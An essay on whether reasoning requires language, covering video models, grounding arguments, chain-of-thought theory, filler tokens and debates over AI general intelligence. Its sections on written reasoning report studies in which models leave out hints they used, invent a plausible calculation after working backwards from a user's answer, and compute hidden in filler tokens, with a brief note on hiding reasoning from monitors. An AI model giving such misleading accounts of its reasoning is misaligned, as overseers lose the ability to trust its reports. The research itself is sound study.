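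*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model that makes eight-second videos. Veo 3 received a picture as the first frame and a written instruction. In one task, the picture showed a maze, and a red circle had to slide along the white path to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts. Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months before Veo 3, solved 14 per cent.

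Ten attempts make a big difference. If a model solves a maze on one attempt in seven, its chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^{10}\approx 0.79$$

so the result shows that Veo 3 can solve such mazes, but not that it does so reliably.

It is also hard to say how much of this is reasoning without language. A language model rewrites the instruction before the video model starts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved some of the problems itself, such as the sudokus. They found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so the video model probably solved those. But Veo 3's success does not refute Rothschild, because its training also included language. It follows written instructions, so it must have learned to connect words with what they describe.

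One comparison counts against a very broad version of his explanation. When the researchers gave it the mazes as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on the small ones but worse on a nine-by-nine grid. It also generally struggled when it had to answer from a picture. A compressed description is therefore not always the easiest thing to reason with, and being able to draw a route may help in finding one.

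Tests by other groups found clear weaknesses. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) reports that video models can keep a scene consistent over a short time but have trouble with long chains of causes, strict geometry and abstract logic. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, gave nine video models 27 kinds of task, such as solving a maze or untying a knot. They scored the whole process as well as the final picture:

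$$\text{score}=C\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{x_k+1}$$

Here $C$ measures how far the video gets towards the goal, $n$ is the number of rules and $x_k$ is the number of times the video breaks rule $k$. A video therefore loses marks if the circle passes through a wall to reach the exit, and also if the circle breaks no rules but never moves.

The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51 per cent, and puzzles with strict rules were the hardest group of tasks. The researchers had kept only tasks that at least one model solved and at least one failed in a trial. That choice partly explains the middling scores, so 51 per cent does not measure how well video models reason in general. Each task also came with a written instruction. The models build up a video from noise in many small steps, and the researchers found that the later steps mostly refine an early guess, even when it is wrong.

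V-JEPA 2, a model Meta released in 2025, is closer to the test Rothschild proposed. It learned from more than a million hours of video without captions, by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicts a learned, abstract summary of those parts rather than every pixel. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is a kind of planning without language, but only for physical actions. Nobody has shown that the model can reason about money, numbers or what someone else believes.

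Rothschild added a note in May 2026 that models like V-JEPA 2 would not change his basic argument. V-JEPA 2 fits his explanation, since it also avoids predicting irrelevant detail. But it learns its abstractions from video rather than from human writers, so compression may matter more than language. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, began from the same observation as Rothschild, that methods that work for text do badly on video. He concluded that researchers need better methods for learning from video, and that language models will never reach general intelligence.

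The systems that currently reason about the widest range of subjects were all trained on a great deal of language. This is strong evidence that language is very useful for building such systems with current methods, but much weaker evidence that a machine needs language to reason broadly, and Rothschild does not claim that it does.

### The octopus under the sea

Riley's argument is about which abilities a model can learn from text. A different objection is that text cannot teach a model what any word means. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this case with a story, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares to Searle's Chinese room. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It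 has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at noticing which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for throwing coconuts and sends B instructions for building one. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus cannot understand them, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. It might get away with a vague compliment. But when a bear attacks A, who asks for help fighting it off with only some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice.

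Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of an utterance and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the forms, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it has. They do not extend this conclusion to systems that also learn from pictures or other data connected with the world, as many chatbots now do.

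The story involves two claims, one about what the octopus can do and one about what it understands. If the octopus stands for today's chatbots, the first claim is wrong, because they give sensible advice about bears. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the octopus had overheard only two people, who may never have mentioned a bear before, while a chatbot's training text contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and catapults. Bender and Koller can still maintain that a chatbot gives good advice without understanding it, but they can no longer use the advice as evidence that understanding is missing.

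In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that thought does not need the senses, because there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything. If so, a model's lack of senses does not show that it cannot think. His argument is against a general principle and does not show that any existing model thinks. It is also most convincing for abstract subjects, since a pure thinker might prove theorems about prime numbers without knowing what a coconut is.

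Whether the octopus knows what "coconut" means depends partly on what meaning is. The German philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, which is why people had to discover that they are the same object. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this distinction to reply to Bender and Koller. If meaning is only reference, a model trained on text has no meanings, unless it gets reference indirectly. If meaning includes sense, the model may have some meanings, because it could learn from text that the morning star appears before sunrise and that astronomers identify it with the evening star.

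The indirect route could be the causal chain that links a chatbot's word "dog" to real dogs through the people who wrote about them. Most people who use the word "quark" have never detected one. They mean what physicists mean by it because they learned the word from others who had learned it from physicists. If learning a word this way is enough for people to mean something by it, it is not obvious why it should never be enough for a chatbot. One difference is that people who borrow a word have usually seen and handled many other things, so they connect the new word to a world they already know.

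### Models of the world inside a network

Some philosophers think a system can represent the world by having the right structure, as a map does. The distances between the dots on a map of France match the distances between the towns, even though the dots do not resemble towns. The structure of a network trained on text could in principle match the world in a similar way. This is an answer to Bender and Koller, because their story is most convincing if we assume that only direct contact with things can give words their meaning.

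There is evidence of such structure in language models. A model turns words and sentences into long lists of numbers called embeddings, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the relations between these lists are rich enough to approximate what a system would learn from the senses. Lupyan and colleagues cite research in which models trained on language learned how colours and other sensations relate to one another. They also point out that people born blind learn much about how things look, largely from what others tell them.

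But a match in structure may not be enough to determine what the words are about. Someone who had only the distances between French towns could draw a map that matched them all and still not know whether it was a mirror image, or whether the dots were towns or stars. More information usually rules out some of these possibilities. Text, for instance, relates red to blood and stop signs as well as to orange. It is an open question whether more information could ever rule out all of them.

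Studies of embeddings also do not show whether a model uses the structure that researchers find. A board game provides a better test, because researchers know exactly what the right internal model would be. *Language and Thought* cites two experiments of this kind, by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) and Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023). Li's team trained a small network to predict the next move in games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, in order, without the rules or any description of the board, but nearly all the network's predictions were legal moves.

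The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the board position from the network's internal activity. The probe correctly identified nearly every square as empty, black or white. To find out whether the network relied on this information, they changed its activity to represent one disc as a different colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

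Nanda's team showed that a much simpler probe could do the same job. For each square, it only has to multiply the network's activity $h$ by fixed numbers $W$ and add a constant:

$$\text{scores for the square}=Wh+b$$

The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. This works well if the options are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than "black", "white" and "empty". The probe's simplicity matters because a complicated probe might compute the position itself from the list of moves, while a simple one can do little more than read what the network has already computed.

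The Othello experiment shows that a network can learn to track something that never appears in its training data, simply because doing so helps it predict what comes next. This refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict symbols can learn only which symbols tend to go together, even though Othello moves are not English and the game has strict rules and no hidden information.

A network can also predict well with a bad internal model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave legal turns and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one network's answers, it included streets that do not exist, some of which crossed over others at impossible angles. These errors were hard to notice on ordinary journeys, but when the researchers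 forced detours, the network failed to find a valid route much more often.

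## Whether language models reason in words

The network that learned Othello kept track of a board that nobody had described to it, so a network can hold useful information in a form that is not language. Yet reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer a hard question, and they get many more answers right when they do. The neuroscientist Andrea de Varda says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that it is "as if they were talking to themselves".

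One version of the claim that complex thought requires language is that a language model can solve hard problems only by writing out its steps in words. Researchers can test this more directly than the version about humans, because they can stop a model from writing or replace what it has written.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer does one round of calculation and passes its results to the next. To produce a token, the model runs the text so far through every layer, so the number of rounds is the same whether the text is "Good" or a hard sum. A longer text adds parallel calculations within each round, but it doesn't add rounds in which one result can build on another.

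Multiplication shows why this is a problem. Someone working out 347 × 68 can take the columns of the answer from right to left:

1. Units: 7 × 8 = 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
2. Tens: (4 × 8) + (7 × 6) + 5 = 79. Write 9 and carry 7.
3. Hundreds: (3 × 8) + (4 × 6) + 7 = 55. Write 5 and carry 5.
4. Thousands: (3 × 6) + 5 = 23. Write 23 in front of the other digits, which gives 23,596.

The same rule works for numbers of any length. If we count columns from zero at the right, and call the digits of the two numbers $a_i$ and $b_j$, the total for column $k$ is

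$$s_k=c_k+\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j$$

where $c_k$ is the carry from the column before. The last digit of $s_k$ goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) notes that each step of the multiplication method children learn at school is easy, involving only two digits and a carry. But each carry depends on the one before it, and a language model writes its answer from the left, starting with the digit this method finds last. If the model writes nothing before the answer, it has to finish the whole calculation in one pass.

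Writing the steps down helps because each token becomes part of the text for the next pass. Once the model has written "carry 7", it can read the 7 and use all its layers for the next column. It can also use its internal activity from earlier passes, but each layer has access only to what lower layers produced, so a finished result can get from the top layer back to the bottom only as a token.

Training also causes part of the difficulty. According to *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a transformer trained in the ordinary way does not learn how each digit of the answer depends on distant digits of the question. A network did learn this when researchers trained it with a method called implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. It could then multiply without writing out the steps, although it had needed them to learn how.

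### What a single pass cannot do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out mathematically how much written steps can add. Their results concern idealised transformers with the best possible weights. What such a transformer can do depends on how many tokens it writes before answering, compared with the length of the question, $n$:

- If it writes nothing, it can solve only problems that need a fixed number of rounds of calculation, however long the question is.
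- If the number of tokens grows very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of $n$, it gains little or nothing.
- If the number grows in proportion to $n$, it can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states. An example is the position of a ball under one of five cups while someone keeps swapping the cups.
- If the number can grow like $n^2$, $n^3$ or any other fixed power of $n$, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in this way.

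They proved the positive results by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. In symbols,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve after writing $t(n)$ tokens.

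If a standard assumption in the theory of computation holds, no transformer can follow an unlimited number of cup swaps without writing down steps. But computer scientists showed in the 1980s that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can multiply numbers of any length if it is wide enough. So written steps are not strictly necessary for multiplication, though they make it much easier for a model to learn.

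These results describe what the best possible transformer could do, and a trained one may do much worse. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested trained transformers on a problem much like the cups. An object can be in any of 60 orientations, and the model has to work out its final orientation after a list of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down the result after every rotation got every list right, up to the longest, which had 128 rotations. When meaningless tokens replaced these steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing.

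Models that had never learned to write steps could follow a short list of rotations in a single pass. Two-layer models kept track of about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Adding layers therefore raises the limit but does not remove it.

He and colleagues also gave the problem in ordinary language to Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. When it could write freely, it got 62 per cent right with four rotations and 29 per cent with eight, but it never got more than 3 per cent right when it could not. The model evidently needed to write something down, but the experiment does not show that it needed words, because symbols recording each orientation would have worked just as well.

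### Dots in place of words

One way to test whether the meaning of the text matters is to have a model produce or read meaningless tokens, called filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Early results suggested that filler was useless. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it than when they answered immediately.

Newer models often do better with filler, even without special training. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. The model got 45 per cent right without filler and 51 per cent with it.

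Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models two kinds of problem: multiplying two four-digit numbers, and working out expressions with five to seven nested operations. The models could not write any steps. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, counting to 100 | Nested sums, no filler | Nested sums, counting to 100 |
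|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.8 | 45.8 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 97.0 | 51.0 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 | 77.9 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 | 95.1 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Even with no filler, several models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any working, far better than most people can in their heads. The researchers wrote the beginning of most models' replies to prevent hidden working. GPT-5.5's provider does not allow this, so its figures are less certain than most of the others.

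Filler helps much less than written steps, and the benefit does not always come from extra calculation. In one experiment, filler still helped the model Qwen3-235B multiply when researchers blocked the filler from receiving any information about the question. The filler may simply have changed how the model divided its attention.

Other experiments show that models sometimes do use filler to work on the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and another model, Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?" They also gave the models small systems of equations to solve. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on the equations from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent.

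Brauer and colleagues then examined the activity at each dot by working out which token the model would have produced if its calculation had stopped at that point. For tungsten and carbon, the two numbers are 74 and 6, and the total is 80. In questions of this kind, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, it had usually found both numbers but not added them.

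To check that this activity affected the answer, they used pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts. They copied the activity at the dots from the first question into the second. In 13 per cent of cases, the model then answered the second question with the first question's answer. That answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model was therefore working on the problem while the text showed only dots.

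But dots cannot replace every written step. Their content is fixed in advance, so they cannot carry a result from the model's top layer back to the bottom one. They let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. In the equations experiment, the activity at the dots looked like the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions rather than a written solution. This is why filler can help with adding two facts but did not help Qwen3-32B follow a list of rotations.

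### Shuffled and irrelevant steps

Another test keeps the words but damages the reasoning. In a study by He and colleagues, four models wrote out their solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers altered the text before the models gave their answers. Replacing the whole chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 82 points for one model on a harder set. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as removing the text did.

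The order of the sentences may still matter. The model had already written them in a sensible order, and by the end one of them usually stated the answer, so the model only had to find it. When the researchers kept just the first half of Qwen3-32B's text on the harder set, the model got 33 per cent right, and the kept text already contained the answer in 38 per cent of cases. The experiment shows that the model mostly works out the answer while it is writing, but not whether it uses the sentences as a person would.

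In *Beyond Semantics*, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) changed the steps during training instead. They trained small transformers to find routes through mazes, with the steps of a standard search method written out before each route. Some transformers were trained on steps that belonged to a different maze. These did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the transformers trained on correct steps often wrote invalid steps before a correct route.

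So text that looks like reasoning can help without being a valid argument. This is less surprising for a maze, because the route is a long series of moves and the network could do some of its step-by-step work while writing it. That would not help with a problem whose answer is a single number or orientation.

### Passing on internal states

If written tokens help mainly because they feed a result back into the network, a model might do without them. Just before it chooses a token, a model has a long list of numbers that contains much more information than the token. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) built a system, Coconut, that feeds this list directly back in as the next input. They first trained it on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with internal ones, a few at a time.

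Coconut used GPT-2, so its scores are low by today's standards. On school mathematics problems it got 34 per cent right, against 43 per cent for the same model with written steps and about 17 per cent with none. On a logic puzzle that required searching through many connected facts, it got 97 per cent right, against 78 per cent for the version with written steps. One possible reason is that a word commits the model to one option, while a list of numbers can keep several open. The system learned its steps from text, so these results do not show that a machine could learn to reason this way without language.

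Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that runs the same block of layers many times before it produces each token. It learns from ordinary text and needs no worked solutions. Models can also reason in tokens that are not words. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ramji and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in abstract symbols that people cannot read.

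*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes Thought Gestalt, a model inspired by the way people soon forget the exact words of a text but remember what happened in it. The model processes one sentence at a time, compresses it into a single list of numbers, and uses up to 40 of these lists in place of the earlier words. A version of GPT-2 needed 5 to 8 per cent more training data, or at least a third more weights, to predict text equally well. The gain is modest, was measured in very small models, and is mostly in predicting text, so the "thoughts" in the title are closer to summaries of sentences.

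All of these methods are still subject to the mathematical limits. He and colleagues point out that a fixed number of internal steps is no better than a fixed number of passes. If the number of internal steps can grow with the problem, they can do the same job as written ones. Long problems need a series of steps that build on one another, but the mathematical results don't require those steps to be in words.

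### What the written steps leave out

Today's reasoning models write out steps in words, and these steps look like an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether the account is complete by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

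Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models by slipping in a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, it had probably used the hint. Brauer and colleagues report that the models often left the hint out of their written reasoning. In many settings they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time, though in some others they did so much more often.

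A model may also settle on an answer before its text shows it. In a 2026 study by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, which Baherwani and colleagues describe, researchers could read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before anyone could have guessed it from the written steps. The steps that followed looked like reasoning but did little to work out the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined the model's internal activity in such cases. They split the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that each tend to appear with a particular idea, and traced how some features affect others. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had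 done the sum, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

That explanation came after the answer, so it shows only that the model could not report its own method. In another of their examples, the model wrote out its steps before answering. A user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated this. Its features showed that it had worked backwards, by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

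Despite these results, written steps can be part of how a model reaches its answer. The hints and suggestions let the models answer without working through the problem. But when a problem is too long for a single pass, a model has to put its intermediate results somewhere in the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitoring system on tasks that require written steps. A long and correct solution to a hard problem is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a few lines of explanation for an easy one.

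### One idea in several languages

The Anthropic study also bears on the form a model's reasoning takes between tokens. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages and led to features for largeness. Other features represented the language of the question and led to the answer "large", "grand" or "大".

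To check this, the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym". The model then gave a word close in meaning to "small", still in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Some of the model's central processing thus seems to be independent of any one language, though not entirely, because the shared features had stronger links to English words than to words in other languages.

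The model could also combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active as it worked out the answer, though neither the question nor the answer named the state. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the state to find the capital.

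The method uses a simplified copy of the model, which misses part of what the original does, and the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. A feature that people label "Texas" may also respond to other things. But the researchers also changed features and got the new answers they had predicted, which is good evidence that the labels are roughly right.

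### Tokens and human response times

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) compared how long people took to solve problems with how many tokens reasoning models wrote before answering them. The seven tasks were sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, other logic problems, reasoning about relations, intuitive judgements about causes, and the ARC challenge, in which the solver sees how pairs of coloured grids differ and applies the same change to a new grid.

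In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report their main results for the model DeepSeek-R1. Within a task, the correlation between the model's token count and people's response times averaged 0.57, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across task averages, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven points. Arithmetic took people and models the least effort, and the ARC challenge took the most.

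In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a model may write more about hard problems only because its training data paired them with longer solutions. They varied how much reasoning another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote on six of the tasks, including a condition with none. This made very little difference to its accuracy on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as one-digit ones.

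Hu and Wang tested the same model and a smaller version, and they defend part of the original finding. They compared easier and harder sums, such as those with two numbers and those with three, and the models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit measurably slowed people when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's text was longer in the same cases. This is hard to explain if the models are merely wordy, but it doesn't settle the point about accuracy, since a model can write more for harder sums without needing the extra text.

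Models and people respond to difficulty in a similar way, but they differ in how they decide when to stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models write more when they get a given problem wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time on the problems they get wrong, presumably because they give up or guess.

### Words as notes and words as thoughts

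De Varda does not think that models reason in language, though he compares the text they write while reasoning to talking to oneself. He points out that this text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and infers that the real calculation is probably abstract and non-linguistic, as he believes it is in people. The errors show that the text is an incomplete record, but not what form the rest of the calculation takes. The internal features that models use across different languages are better evidence for his conclusion.

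In a note added to *Language and Thought* in May 2026, Rothschild says that reasoning models support his view that language is a powerful medium of thought. He has a point, because the best current systems became much better at reasoning when developers trained them to write at length. But these systems had already learned to predict text, so words were the medium they were best prepared to use. Nobody has yet trained an equally large model to reason mainly through internal states, so we do not know whether words are the best medium for a machine.

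A model's written steps resemble the notes that someone makes while doing a long sum on paper. The person multiplies and adds in their head but would soon lose track without the notes. The model's steps likewise store results that a later pass needs, and their wording may also influence what the model does next. For example, the sentence "this assumes that the number is even" can lead the model to check the assumption, because a check often followed such sentences in its training text. A row of private symbols would carry the same information but might not prompt the check.

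The evidence counts against the strong claim that a model can reason only in words. Models can connect a few facts, solve small equations and multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. For longer problems, they have to pass intermediate results on to later steps, and these results can be words, other symbols or lists of numbers. However, all the models in these experiments that work with general knowledge learned it from text, so the experiments cannot show whether a machine could have acquired such reasoning without language.

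They also leave open whether the internal activity is anything like Fodor's inner code. Features for "small" and "opposite" that are shared across several languages resemble the words of such a code. But finding a feature for each part of "John loves Mary" does not show how the model represents who loves whom.

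## Which kinds of thought current models can be credited with

A model that adds two numbers while writing only dots is doing more than its text shows. Someone could accept this and still deny that the model thinks, because people use "think" to mean several things, and a system might do some of them without the others.

### Five kinds of credit

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a journey and mentions that the railway has cancelled the 6.15 train. We could credit the chatbot with any of five things:

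- Ability at the task. The evidence is simply that its routes work, including for journeys unlike any in its training data.
- A belief that the train is cancelled. If the chatbot has this belief, it should treat the train as cancelled whatever the user asks next and however the user words it.
- Responsiveness to reasons. The chatbot should drop the 6.15 because of the cancellation, keep it if the only news is that the station café is shut, and put it back if the report turns out to be wrong.
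- Understanding of what a cancellation is. It might work out without a hint that the next train will be crowded. People who agree with Searle would say that no answer could show this.
- Consciousness, which means that the chatbot experiences something while it plans. With people, we rely on what they report and on how similar they are to us. A chatbot's reports are poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who were describing their own experiences.

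A pocket calculator has the ability to do arithmetic, but hardly anyone credits it with the other four. Evidence for beliefs and for responsiveness to reasons can also come from inside a system, as in the experiment that replaced a model's features for Texas with features for California. Complex thought requires ability and some responsiveness to reasons, but it may not require consciousness.

### The case for general intelligence

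Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, say that it does. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes much of their argument, which has four steps:

1. People are the clearest example of general intelligence. They have abilities in many subjects and more than a superficial grasp of them. A calculator lacks general intelligence, although it calculates better than anyone.
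2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models meet that standard, and we credit individual people on much weaker evidence.

They do not think any single test is decisive. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers:

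| Tier | What it requires | Their verdict on the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people make any |

Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. Models state falsehoods, but people have false memories too. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a single year. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models do not set their own goals, but neither would an Oracle of Delphi that gave correct answers only when asked.

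The argument depends mostly on the expert tier, because adequate conversation has become weak evidence of thought. It is also mainly about ability. If "general intelligence" means strong performance in many subjects, showing that a system has it is fairly easy, but that doesn't establish whether the system has beliefs or understands anything.

Readers of Daily Nous found other weaknesses. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a definition based on what humans can do, but dismiss the requirement of bodily skills as a human-centred bias. They could avoid this inconsistency by limiting the claim to tasks that need no body. Will Conner thought they dealt too quickly with the idea that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations. The comparison with the oracle is a good answer if the question is only whether models reason, since someone who solves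 every problem they are given is reasoning, even if they never choose a problem themselves. It is less convincing if general intelligence includes deciding what is worth doing.

### What a system's origin shows

In a reply to Chen and colleagues on the same page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin agrees that we judge other people by their behaviour, but says we also know they are people. This knowledge matters because the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another.

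Maudlin draws an analogy with fruit in a grocery shop, where he can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If he learned that many people had spent years making objects that only look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. He would be using everything he knew, not showing bias against the objects.

Maudlin calls this an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best fits all the evidence. When a person answers a hard question without help, the best explanation is that they worked it out in roughly the way we would. With a chatbot, we also know that engineers built it and that it never grew up or went to school, which makes other explanations more likely. He would more readily credit a silicon alien with thought, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

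Maudlin is right about this, and it is a problem for the third step of the argument. Even if fairness requires us to ask the same things of people and machines, the same answer need not prove as much in both cases. The earlier example with invented numbers showed this for fluency.

However, someone who doubts that a piece of fruit is real can cut it open. Researchers can similarly test a chatbot with a new and difficult problem, which an imitation good enough for ordinary conversation may fail to solve. They can also examine a model's internal workings. The neural network that learned to predict Othello moves represented the state of the board, and nobody could have discovered this just from knowing that engineers had built it. Leon Bergen, the linguist among Chen's colleagues, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. If he is right, we can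 learn less about how a model works from knowing how it was made than Maudlin suggests.

In reply to another reader, Maudlin also makes the stronger claim that no performance could be good enough on its own, because a huge look-up table like Block's could produce the same output. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be a practical size. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. We know that Block's table is unintelligent because we know it only looks up its answers, and language models do not work that way.

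### Systems built to pass the test

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that developers now treat the signs of thought as a specification and build systems to produce them, rather than looking for those signs in their systems. Using the same signs to decide whether a system thinks is then circular.

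He recommends using "as if" to describe what models do. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but it doesn't behave like a lawyer in every respect, such as caring whether a statement is true. He compares it to a person who gives a talk on astrophysics without having mastered the subject, which only a listener who knows some astrophysics will notice.

This is a serious objection to using conversation as evidence. Chatbots were trained partly on people's ratings of their answers, so it isn't surprising that people find the answers impressive. The objection is much weaker for tasks where success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. Developers also train models on such tasks, but a model can't pass a test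 of working code just by sounding like a programmer.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof that a computer can check is even further from persuasive prose. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have a formula, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, that estimates how many primes there are up to $x$. For a million, it gives about 78,627, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error always stays within a certain limit:

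$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the true number of primes up to $x$, for any $x$ from 2 upwards, and $C$ is a fixed number.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he found with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for writing mathematics. A program can check that each step in Lean follows from earlier ones. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) explains that the program doesn't need to understand the argument or find it convincing.

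The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The statement in Lean says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement, and not something similar but easier.
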